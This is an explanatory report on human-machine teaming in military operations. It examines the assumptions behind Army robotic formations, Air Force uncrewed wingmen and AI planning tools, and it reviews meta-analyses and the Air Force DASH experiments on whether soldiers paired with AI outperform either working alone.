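# Human-Machine Teaming in Military Operations: Assumptions That Need Validation Before AI Is Fielded

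## What is a human-machine team, and what do military plans take for granted about it?

In human-machine teaming, people and AI-enabled systems share a task and each depends on what the other does. Armed forces apply the term to pairings as different as a planning staff with generative AI software and a fighter pilot with a pair of uncrewed jets. The Atlantic Council (2023) found that the United States, Australia, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Turkey and India each had at least one active programme for such jets, known as loyal wingmen. It argued that any discussion of teaming should also cover the full range of work people do with software agents.

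US military plans for autonomous systems have grown quickly. Military Times' *Recap* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said the Pentagon wanted to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions and was requesting roughly $50 billion to do so. That month the US Army ordered a new command for autonomous systems. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) reports that its priorities for purchase and fielding (issuing a system to units for operational use) by fiscal 2028 include combat vehicles, minefield breaching and crewed-uncrewed teaming. These purchases depend on assumptions about how soldiers and machines will work together in combat, and planners formed several of those assumptions before they had a machine to test them on.

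### What makes it a team

*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 report by a US National Academies committee, uses a definition from earlier research in which a human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. Researchers who study human teams look for a common goal, assigned roles and members who need one another's work. This interdependence is the most important part of the definition. Because of it, the committee concludes that adding up the members' individual performances cannot give the team's performance, which affects all testing.

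*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024), a policy guide from the British defence institute RUSI and the American Special Competitive Studies Project, similarly describes teaming as a feedback loop between human and machine that changes the behaviour of both. For example, an operator sends a drone into contested airspace under rules of engagement that limit what it does. The drone then classifies targets without direct intervention, which changes what the operator decides next. The guide contrasts this with artillery, where the gunner knows what a gun can do and can predict the result, and the gun produces no behaviour or information of its own for the gunner to take into account. It also distinguishes teaming from full autonomy, in which humans design and start the system but play no further part in its decisions.

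Three cases show the range of human-machine teams, and the first is a staff with a planning aid. COA-GPT, an experimental platform from the Army Research Laboratory, generates and compares courses of action, the candidate plans a commander chooses from. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, the laboratory took it to the exercise Project Convergence Capstone 6 in July 2026 to try to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. Leaders at several levels direct the software's agents by drawing on a shared map. The staff and the software depend on each other because the software supplies the options and the staff must tell it, in a form it can use, what the plan should achieve.

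The second case uses robotic ground vehicles. Young and Winstead (2025), in *Human-Machine Integration*, describe the US Army's first robotics platoon, which has 18 infantry soldiers. Nine form a ground section with three teams. Each team has an armed robotic vehicle that takes two soldiers to run: a gunner, who leads the team, and an operator. Two of the teams also have a soldier with a four-legged reconnaissance robot. Five more soldiers fly a reconnaissance drone, an armed drone and loitering munitions, which circle before diving on a target. The remaining four form the headquarters. The machines go ahead of the rifle squads to meet the enemy first.

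The third case is the pilot with uncrewed wingmen. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are semi-autonomous jets designed to fly beside crewed fighters such as the F-35, extend their sensors and weapons, and take on risks that pilots would otherwise face. The Air Force ordered the first two types into production in June 2026, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026).

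### Team or tool

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "team", and the National Academies committee sets out his objection at length. He doubts that designers can deliver the perfect teammate that the word implies, and expects users to end up misled and disappointed. He prefers the terms "supertools", "tele-bots" or "active appliances". Those names make clear to users that the system serves human goals and that the human stays in control, and they leave designers free to offer help in forms that no human colleague would.

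The committee granted that the argument had merit and that current AI systems fall well short of what an effective teammate must do. It kept the word anyway, mostly for reasons of research and design. A unit of people and AI can meet the formal definition of a team, with interdependent roles in a task too complex for one agent. Treating it as a team lets people apply existing research on how members back one another up and adapt to changing demands. The need for coordination also grows as the technology becomes more capable. The committee held that calling something a team does not imply equal authority or responsibility. It answered the objection that only humans can be teammates by noting that armed forces have long worked with animals. On this account, a rifle, a helmet or a map remains a tool, however heavily a soldier relies on it, because it has no interdependent role in the work.

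Both sides want a human in charge, but they focus on how the word "teammate" affects different people. The committee thinks it sets a demanding target for engineers, while Shneiderman is concerned that users may credit a machine with abilities it lacks, such as noticing that they are in trouble. Both can be right, and experiments are needed to find out whether soldiers make that mistake. The US Army's usual term is "human-machine integration", which the Army's Protection Professional Bulletin defines as joining humans and machines into one cohesive system or unit. That definition fits either view.

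Much of the equipment in today's "integrated" formations would count as tools by the feedback test of Kaushal and colleagues. The robotic dogs and small throwable robots in the Army's platoon are teleoperated, meaning a soldier steers every move. In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, Ryseff (2024) adds that most military discussion has concerned machines that replace people in dangerous jobs. He argues that doing the same tasks with robots would not transform warfare, and that any large gain would have to come from combining the different abilities of people and machines. Testers can find out whether a robot can replace a scout by watching the robot, but to find out whether the two are better together, they have to watch both and compare the pair with each working alone.

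### How an assumption enters a programme

In the summer of 2023 General James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, told soldiers at Fort Liberty that "we should never again trade blood for first contact". His example, reported in Army Times' *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (2023), was a river crossing, where the Army should not use the soldiers on the assault bridge to find out where the enemy is. By the following March, the wording in Military Times' *The robots are coming* (2024) had changed from "should" to "will". *The Right Way to Get to Human-Machine Integration* (Dooley and Miles, 2025) reports that Secretary Christine Wormuth, the Army's civilian head, stated the same goal, and that the Army began its integrated-formations initiative in 2023 to meet it.

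A phrase of this kind is a brief operating concept. It states how a force intends to fight, and staffs then have to turn it into people, money and dates. In September 2023 the Army picked an infantry company at Fort Moore, now Fort Benning, to form the robotics platoon. Young and Winstead say the platoon's size was based on the soldiers the company had available and the machines that industry and the Army's laboratories could supply. They call the result the "minimal viable structure and manning that is thought to be operationally effective", but offer no measurements to support that judgment. The Army first requested money for such formations in its fiscal 2025 budget, asking for $33 million. Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Have First Human-Machine Integrated Formation Platoons In FY ‘27* reported a target date while the effort was still in development. In February 2026 Fort Benning opened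 a three-week pilot course for leaders. Its director told Murnin (2026), in *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*, that graduates were likely to return to units with a robotic formation.

In March 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave a figure of 1,000 uncrewed wingmen. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that this number came from assigning two to each of 200 planned new fighters and two to each of 300 F-35s.

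2 × 200 + 2 × 300 = 1,000

Kendall insisted that this was a planning assumption, not an inventory objective. But Carberry quotes him as saying it would be used to analyse basing, organisational structures, training and range requirements, and sustainment. Those studies therefore all assumed that a fighter would work with two wingmen. By September 2024 the assumed ratio had risen. Janes records Kendall telling reporters that he had started with a range of three to five per crewed aircraft and that larger numbers were now under discussion. For the same 500 fighters, three to five would mean 1,500 to 2,500 wingmen. Meanwhile, the original figure was described in print as the programme's "long-term goal".

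The Air Force has since begun buying wingmen and expects to have more than 150 by the end of the decade. Trevithick (2026) reports a newer plan in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. The service ordered the airframes in June 2026 but will not name the main supplier of the software that flies them until summer 2027. That software will largely determine how much of a pilot's attention each wingman needs, and so how many wingmen a pilot can use. The Air Force can reverse a poor first choice of software because it owns a common architecture that lets it move programs between aircraft and vendors. A wrong ratio of wingmen to pilots would be harder to undo once bases, training ranges and maintenance crews exist to match it.

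Army officials describe the process differently. The U.S. Army's *Future of human-machine integration must bring right mix of robotic elements* describes a repeated cycle in which developers use doctrine and training to work out what the robots need to do, and the Army then revises doctrine and training based on experiments with the robots. Rainey, too, wanted units to experiment continually so that the results could guide force design and funding. This approach is reasonable, because an army that waited for certainty would never buy anything. But it depends on the Army running experiments early and honestly enough to change a number that other offices have already based plans on.

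### Verification and validation

Engineers verify that a system meets its written specification, and separately validate that the system and its crew do what the operation needs. A specification for an uncrewed wingman might require it to hold formation, recognise a given radar at a given distance and carry out an order within a set number of seconds. An aircraft could meet all these requirements and still fail validation if its pilot were too busy in a fight to give the order.

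In February 2026 the Air Force said that it had run government-owned autonomy software on both prototype aircraft in the wingman programme, and it treated this as proof that software could move across vendors and platforms. This is verification, because it shows that an interface works as designed, but it does not show whether a pilot gains anything. The programme's licensing terms come closer to validation, because the service will pay a vendor's full fee only if the software provides a combat capability "aligned with warfighter needs and feedback".

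A team's performance is not the sum of its members' performances, so verifying the machine, however thoroughly, does not validate the team. Ryseff says the Defense Department's metrics should measure the skills the combined team needs, not the AI model in isolation. Validating the team requires people working with the machine, but decisions about crews and purchases come before the machine is ready. Developers therefore use stand-ins, which imitate the missing capability with a hidden operator, a simulation or a substitute vehicle, as the Army did in its trials of Robotic Combat Vehicles. A stand-in can test an assumption only if someone has stated it precisely enough for a trial to show that it is wrong.

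### Six assumptions, stated so that they can fail

The most general assumption is that the team will outperform the person or the machine alone, a condition known as complementarity. Kaushal and colleagues argue for it from comparative advantage. People generally do better at tasks rich in context and at creative exploration, machines at tasks that demand speed, precision, repetition or very large volumes of data, and so a pairing of the two can beat both. The decision that hangs on it is whether to put a person and a machine on the same task at all, or to give the task to one of them. Write H for the person's score on a set of tasks, M for the machine's and T for the team's. The assumption is that

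T > max(H, M)

and it is false for that task if T is no higher than the better of the other two. Comparing the team with the unaided soldier alone is too lenient a test. If the machine by itself scores above the team, the human is costing the unit performance, and Ryseff points out where that leads: commanders would have to choose between AI without human oversight and an advantage for adversaries who have no such scruple.

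He also shows why a better machine doesn't always make a better team, using the example of software that detects improvised bombs. Suppose soldiers find 80 of 100 bombs. A detector that finds 70, all among those 80, adds nothing. A detector that finds only 15, all among the 20 the soldiers miss, could raise the team's total to 95. A buyer who tested each detector without the soldiers would choose the first.

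The National Academies committee judges that a human-AI team will outperform its members working alone only if the humans can understand and predict the AI system, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in a timely way. Most of the remaining assumptions are versions of these conditions.

Military plans assume that soldiers will trust the machine the right amount, relying on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. DARPA, the US defence research agency, built a programme on the idea that explanations help produce such trust. In a passage Ryseff quotes, the agency calls AI that can explain itself essential if users are to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. Funding for explanation features depends on that belief, and so does the amount of practice soldiers get before a machine is issued to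 them. Ryseff disputes this remedy and would instead have soldiers work repeatedly with prototypes under realistic conditions until they know a machine's strengths and weaknesses as they know a colleague's. The Australian Army's occasional paper *From Tools to Teammates* likewise treats trust as a matter of training and institutional change as well as technology.

The test of any remedy is to compare how often soldiers accept the machine's advice when it is right and when it is wrong, so the experimenter has to know which advice is right. If soldiers accept good and bad advice at nearly the same rate, their trust is not calibrated, whether that rate is high or low. A questionnaire on how much they trust the machine cannot show whether their trust is calibrated, because soldiers may report great confidence whether or not the machine deserves it.

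The third assumption is that a human check will catch the machine's errors in time. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, relies on it for the AI agents his command is using on Army networks. "The humans are checking their work", he said in October 2026 (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*). For now a human is in the loop for all of that work, and the command decides task by task what the agents may do unsupervised as they prove their abilities. Weapons policy rests on a similar assumption. A 2012 US directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and in an Army experiment on breaching obstacles, a counter-drone turret could fire only with human authorisation.

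A checker is useful only if several conditions are met together. Boardman and Butcher, writing for a NATO working group that the National Academies committee cites, list freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it and alter its behaviour, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system. Time is the easiest of these to measure. A person must be able to notice an error, decide and intervene before the error takes effect. Evaluators can therefore test the assumption by planting errors at a known rate in the machine's output and counting how many the checker stops before they do harm. The assumption fails if too many errors get through, including those the checker spots too late to stop. The 2012 directive complicates this test because it does not require real-time control. When a person exercises judgement only before launch,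 nobody checks the weapon as it acts, so the safeguard depends on how accurately that person predicted what the weapon would do.

Fourth, plans assume that a small crew can direct many machines. The number that one person or crew can direct effectively is called the span of control. Dooley and Miles describe the Army's vision as one soldier controlling many robotic platforms on a variety of missions, and Kendall's rising ratios reflect the same hope for pilots. Kaushal and colleagues extend the idea to headquarters, where staffs can shrink and lower echelons can control more to the extent that software takes over staff functions. This assumption probably affects budgets most directly, because it determines the number of soldiers in a platoon, seats in a control vehicle and aircraft in an order.

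Current units are still far from the vision. The Army's first platoon needs nine soldiers in its ground section for three armed vehicles and two robotic dogs. An older Breaking Defense report described a similar pattern with larger machines, where each Robotic Combat Vehicle in the field had its own remote driver and remote gunner. A fair test would keep the crew the same and add machines one at a time. The assumption is false for that crew if, before the crew has the planned number of machines, useful work stops increasing, machines sit idle waiting for orders, or the crew loses track of the fight around it. The test should count everyone involved, including the people who repair and support the machines. Kaushal and colleagues warn that this work may create jobs that are hard to automate, so fewer operators need not mean a smaller force.

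The fifth assumption is that cooperation will survive danger, fatigue and jamming. The Army has written this into a requirement. In July 2026 it chose four companies to build prototypes that can breach minefields and complex obstacles under enemy observation and fire, under autonomous control from beyond the line of sight. The Army Research Laboratory aims to develop systems for places where communications are denied, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. Army leaders acknowledged in 2024 that human-machine formations need a working network and protection from cyberattack. A unit's own robots, drones and radios can also jam one another, so Young and Winstead tell commanders to plan their radio frequencies carefully.

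Engineers are less familiar with the human side of teaming. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), which Army Futures Command sponsored, examines the difficulties the Army may meet when it pairs soldiers with AI. It describes how soldiers in the best small units become close enough to recognise one another in the dark by silhouette and gait. It expects lessons from civilian life to help, but only with "substantial contextualization". Whether soldiers and machines can develop a comparable bond, and keep it under fire, affects the decision to send robots in first with fewer people behind them, and how a programme divides its money between radio links and onboard autonomy. To test the assumption that they can, a unit would run the same mission twice, once rested and with good links, and once tired, under pressure and jammed. If the team's advantage disappears in the second run, or if soldiers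 leave the machines behind and fight without them, the assumption is false for those conditions. Danger is harder to reproduce than fatigue or jamming, because experimenters may not put soldiers in real peril.

The last assumption is that the machine will act within the commander's intent. This is the purpose of an operation and the end state the commander wants, which subordinates need to know so that they can act sensibly when their orders no longer fit events. RAND observes that the best staffs internalise a commander's style and needs over time. The Army Research Laboratory is building systems that take commands in natural language and interpret what the operator intends, which assumes that a machine can have some equivalent of that understanding. Amar Marathe, who manages the laboratory's COA-GPT programme, says that communicating intent clearly to machines across a distributed team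 of soldiers and systems is a major scientific hurdle. Drawing lines on a shared map may reduce misunderstanding about where a unit should go, but it does not explain why the unit should go there. Ryseff doubts that data will ever give machines this understanding. He writes that an algorithm may find a battalion of enemy vehicles in an image without understanding why their commander put them there.

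How much a commander may delegate depends on this assumption, especially when jamming cuts the link and the machine has only the instructions it received beforehand. Evaluators can test the assumption with a method armies already use on junior officers. They would give the machine and several human subordinates the same order and statement of purpose, then change the situation so that carrying out the order would defeat the purpose. The assumption is false if the machine still follows the order as worded, or departs from it in ways the commander would not have accepted from the humans.

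## Does a soldier with AI do better than either alone?

Evaluators can measure complementarity as the gap between the team's score (T) and the better of the scores that the human (H) and the machine (M) get alone:

C = T − max(H, M)

Many trials report only T − H, the team's improvement over an unaided human. This improvement can be large even when C is negative, because a weak human using a strong machine may improve a great deal and still do worse than the machine alone.

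### How much a pairing could gain

Suppose a soldier and an AI system each classify the same 100 vehicles as friendly or hostile. The soldier gets 20 wrong and the AI 15. How well they could do together depends on whether they get the same vehicles wrong.

If their errors are independent, the AI is as likely to fail on a vehicle the soldier gets wrong as on any other. It therefore fails on 15 percent of the soldier's 20 errors, or 3 vehicles, and at least one of the two is right about the other 97. If the AI instead errs only where the soldier does, both are wrong about the same 15 vehicles. The pair can then get at most 85 right, the same as the AI alone.

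| Vehicles | Errors independent | AI errs only where the soldier errs |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 80 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 5 |
| Only the soldier right | 12 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 15 |
| Ceiling for the team | 97 | 85 |

To reach the ceiling, the team would have to pick the right answer every time its members disagree. With independent errors, they disagree on 29 vehicles, and the AI is right on 17 of those. A soldier who always defers to the AI scores 68 + 17 = 85, and one who never does scores 80. Choosing at random would average 82.5, which is worse than the AI alone. To beat the AI alone, the soldier has to resolve at least 18 of the 29 disagreements correctly, which requires some sign of who is wrong, such as poor light on the camera or knowledge of which units are nearby.

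A buyer can't tell from the AI's accuracy alone what the ceiling is or how well the soldier will choose. Suppose a less accurate AI gets 30 vehicles wrong, independently of the soldier. Both are wrong on 6, so the ceiling is 94, which is 9 points higher than with the more accurate AI whose errors all overlap with the soldier's. The soldier has a harder task with the less accurate AI, however, because the two disagree on 38 vehicles and the soldier must settle at least 25 of those correctly to beat an unaided score of 80.

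Ryseff applies this reasoning to procurement. He warns against letting developers raise a model's accuracy by picking the "lowest-hanging fruit", because the easiest errors to remove may be on cases that soldiers already get right. When a machine is meant to assist people, he wants the Defense Department to make sure its skills complement theirs. An extreme example is his bomb detector, which finds only 15 bombs, all of which soldiers miss.

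Smoke, distance and camouflage hide vehicles from both cameras and human eyes, so it is optimistic to assume that a soldier and a camera-based AI viewing the same scene in the same light will make independent errors. An AI with a thermal or radar sensor is more likely to make errors on different vehicles than the soldier does. Buyers could check the overlap early and cheaply by giving the same images to soldiers and the AI separately and counting the ones that both get wrong. That count gives an upper limit on the team's accuracy before anyone has built a shared interface. Only a trial of the pair can show how much of the possible gain soldiers achieve.

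### What experiments on people and AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported scores for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 comparisons, which the paper converted to a common scale, Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

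On average in these experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the average C was negative.

Results vary widely around the average. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people used the same interface to spot fake hotel reviews and to classify photographs of birds, and the AI was 73 percent accurate at both. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and the pair scored 69, so C was −4 points. On the birds, people alone scored 81 percent and the pair scored 90, so C was +9 points. A buyer who knew only the AI's accuracy could not have predicted which pair would do better than both the person and the AI alone.

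The same pattern held across the whole collection. The combination beat both members when the human was the better one (g = 0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly, but it fits the arithmetic of the 29 disagreements. If it is right, the soldier in the vehicle example, who is slightly worse than the AI, may not be good at judging when to overrule it.

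The effect also depended on the type of task. Decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, showed a loss (g = −0.27). Creation tasks, in which they produce something open-ended, showed a gain (g = 0.19), but it was based on only 34 comparisons and was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Identifying a vehicle is a decision task, and drafting a plan is a creation task. Choosing between drafted plans is also a decision task, so a headquarters that uses AI for planning does both.

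Most of those experiments used AI that classified or predicted. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI. It uses AI agents to find papers, extract the results and pool them, and is updated as new studies appear. The run of 26 October 2026 covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

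The second figure is based on much less evidence than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons (about 9 percent) came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two collections show the same pattern, even though they share almost no studies, were built by different methods, and cover different kinds of AI.

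Both analyses offer some support for giving people and machines separate parts of a job. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 collection, the human took the AI's input and made the final decision, so both did the whole task. Only three experiments assigned them separate sub-tasks in advance, too few for a firm result. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues drew on more studies and found that dividing the work was associated with better team performance relative to the human or AI alone, whichever was better. They call the analysis exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. Still, armies that want teams to outperform both the soldier and the machine have some reason to prefer designs in which the machine searches one area while the soldier watches another over designs in which the soldier reviews everything the machine produces.

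*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 result, coding whether participants learned afterwards if their answers had been right. It concludes that such feedback, along with explanations from the AI, may improve the combination. Soldiers in combat often never find out whether a distant vehicle was what they took it for. If feedback does matter, they would have to get it in training, where an instructor knows the answer.

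*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from a large experiment on checking other people's work. In it, 288 researchers were randomly assigned to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published social science findings. Some teams worked without AI, some had an AI assistant, and some were led by the AI. The assisted teams did better than the AI-led ones but had no measurable advantage over the teams without AI, and they detected fewer of the major errors. Staff officers do similar work when they check a plan for mistakes, though they have less time and less information.

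These studies are a limited guide to combat. Participants in the 2024 collection included doctors, students and online crowdworkers. In the 2026 update, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, so their results may understate what trained soldiers would gain. The 2024 collection also excludes tasks that a person or a machine cannot attempt alone. A robot that carries a sensor where no soldier could survive might be worth having whatever its C on an identification test.

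An army may also have to keep a human on the task for legal or ethical reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that improvement over the unaided human is then a useful measure, because the machine can't be used alone. But the army should still test the machine alone, so that commanders know how much performance they lose by keeping a human in control. That loss may grow, because the losses in the 2024 study were concentrated where the AI outperformed the human, and AI is improving faster than people at many tasks.

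### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Most participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from control screens during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each sprint focuses on one. Software teams have two weeks to build a tool for that decision, with feedback from battle managers, and crews then use the tools in simulated combat.

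**DASH 1**, in April 2025, focused on deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable in response to something on the battlefield, from attacking it to resupplying it. Four companies and a military coding team worked with American and Canadian battle managers. According to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), crews first completed a baseline phase with only their usual tools, then used the new software in similar but not identical scenarios.

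The crews' average decision time fell sevenfold when they used the software, a result that measures the team of humans and software together. The other results Henley reports are for the software itself, which responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate. The crews worked without the software first, so they had more practice by the time they used it. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold change, but it could explain part of it. The Air Force could have removed this doubt by having half the crews start with the software.

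**DASH 2** followed in July, with six companies and one military team. The task was to match a target with the best available weapon. The organisers compared crews working alone with crews using software on speed, quantity and quality. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with comparable accuracy. One company's tool scored about 70 percent for validity, and a single correction would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

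Officials' figures for this sprint are hard to reconcile. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, compared roughly 8 seconds for the software with 16 minutes for the operators, which is 120 times faster. He also counted 10 options from the software and 3 from the operators, about three times as many rather than 30. The two men may have been describing different runs or steps. The software was faster by every figure, but none is precise enough to plan a headquarters around.

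The number of options generated reflects the software's output alone and is a poor measure of the team's success. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading them all would have left the crew about 0.6 seconds for each. The software ranked its suggestions and the crew looked at the top of the list, so the quality of the ranking mattered far more than the number of suggestions.

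Accounts from DASH 2 suggest that people and software made different mistakes, which would allow a team to do much better than either alone. Claude said that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, a tool might pick an infrared-guided weapon without taking account of cloud, and an experienced battle manager could catch that. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs a sensor on something, he automatically thinks of a particular reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. The software could suggest the satellite. These are anecdotes, and nobody has published a count of how often people and software made the same mistakes.

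**DASH 3** required complete courses of action, such as a long-range strike with its refuelling and jamming support, or a plan to move aircraft from a damaged base. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* dates the experiment to December 2025, but a photograph caption in the 505th Command and Control Wing's *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy* dates it to September. Six companies and a military team again built the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

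In the Air Force's statement on this sprint, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Ohlund says that machines generated recommendations "up to 90% faster" than humans and that 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. The humans typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable and valid. The speed figure is imprecise, because cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves almost two minutes, and Ohlund also says that the tools took less than one.

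The scores of 97 and 48 compare the best software tool alone (M) with people alone (H). Henley gives no viability score for the plans that crews produced with the software's help, so C is unknown. Picking the best of several tools after seeing their scores also tends to overstate how good that tool is, because some of its lead over the others may have been luck. A buyer would want that tool's score on new problems.

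With M at 97, a crew could add at most 3 points on this measure, but viability may be too crude to show what the crew contributes. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a foundation to build on. A viable plan can still be worse than the version an officer would make from it, so a test of the team would have to score the finished plan.

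Weather is another reason for caution about the 97 percent. The simulation could not fully include it, so staff announced closed airfields and delays themselves. DASH 3 therefore gives little evidence on whether the new tools would have avoided mistakes like Claude's example from the previous sprint, a bad recommendation involving cloud.

### Were the human planners a fair comparison?

Critics could object that the AI tools outperformed the Air Force's planners because the planners were given an unfamiliar job, and Ohlund concedes most of the facts behind that objection. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), he says that the organisers gave operators an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, spanning air, sea, space and cyberspace. Most had trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with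 two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also worked with unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data, and the organisers deliberately put them under time pressure.

Ohlund replies that the software was in an unfamiliar position too. Humans and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. Under pressure, the humans forgot or misremembered parts of it, and the best software did not. He says the pressure was included because battle managers would face it in a real fight, and the mixed problems because the Air Force is building a network to connect those domains.

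This reply justifies the choice of scenario, but the contest was still uneven. The company behind the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, while the operators got the original pages. The software's time of less than a minute excludes that preparation, which people would have to repeat in a war whenever the data changed.

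The 48 percent is therefore a score for people working outside their specialities from a short briefing, and should not be treated as the standard of human planning. It may still be a realistic score for the job the Air Force has in mind. Mucheberger had said after DASH 2 that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, and officers like him might have to use those systems in a joint war. DASH 3 is good evidence that software can help such officers with facts they have had no time to learn. It does not show whether the software plans better than a staff with a specialist for each domain. The Air Force could test that by adding such a staff to the next experiment and giving that staff the cleaned-up data.

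Even if the software were clearly better at generating courses of action, it would be doing only part of the planning. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that this is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

### From single decisions to a chain

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three tasks from the 2025 sprints in an experiment called Multi-DASH, or MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, the next matched weapons to that action and the last built a course of action around the match. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes software from the Air Force Research Laboratory that passed data between tools from different companies. Space Force members worked in the crews for the first time.

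The main published result is an estimate by one participant, Captain Adam Sochia. He said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could complete five or six with the tool. The estimate does cover people and software together, but his team had gained a week's practice in between. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way and that initial trends showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

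Accuracy matters more in a chain of tools than in a single step, because each tool builds on the last one's output. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time, their errors are independent and any one error spoils the plan, only 73 percent of plans will be free of errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A crew could help a lot by catching mistakes between steps. If it saw only the final plan, it would find mistakes harder to trace, and any time it saved might come from skipping those intermediate checks.

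The most recent sprint put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (September 2026), Henley reports that the researchers measured baseline runs with and without the companies' software and showed crews and developers the results as they went. Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory said the event demonstrated that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental capacity. The release gives no figures for speed or the share of plans judged viable.

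Frost has also claimed full complementarity, telling Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that human-machine teams will be able to "outperform any person or machine working independently". The published DASH results support the narrower claim that crews decide faster with the software than without it. To test Frost's claim, the Air Force would have to score three sets of plans for the same problems: those the crews make alone, the software's unedited top-ranked plans, and those the crews submit after using the software. Some of those scores may already exist, because the Air Force Research Laboratory's human performance researchers collected data on operators' performance and teaming during DASH 2. Scoring plans from future sprints will be harder, because Ohlund wants those sprints to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, and judges will have to agree on what makes one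 plan better than another.

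## Will soldiers trust the machine the right amount and catch its mistakes?

Soldiers can rely too much or too little on a machine's advice. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice they accept, and under-reliance is the share of right advice they reject. Soldiers with calibrated trust keep both low.

Suppose two soldiers each receive the same 100 recommendations about whether a vehicle is hostile, and 80 of the recommendations are right.

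| | Soldier A | Soldier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 64 | 78 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 16 | 2 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 80 |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 10% |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 2.5% |
| Correct final answers | 68 | 96 |

Both soldiers accept 80 recommendations, and both might rate their trust in the machine at four out of five on a questionnaire. But Soldier A accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate and ends up with fewer correct answers than the machine alone. A unit's average rating can mislead even more. If half a platoon follows the machine every time and the other half ignores it, the average looks moderate although nobody has calibrated trust.

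To measure either rate, experimenters should record each soldier's answer before showing the machine's. Otherwise they can't tell soldiers who followed the advice from soldiers who already agreed with it.

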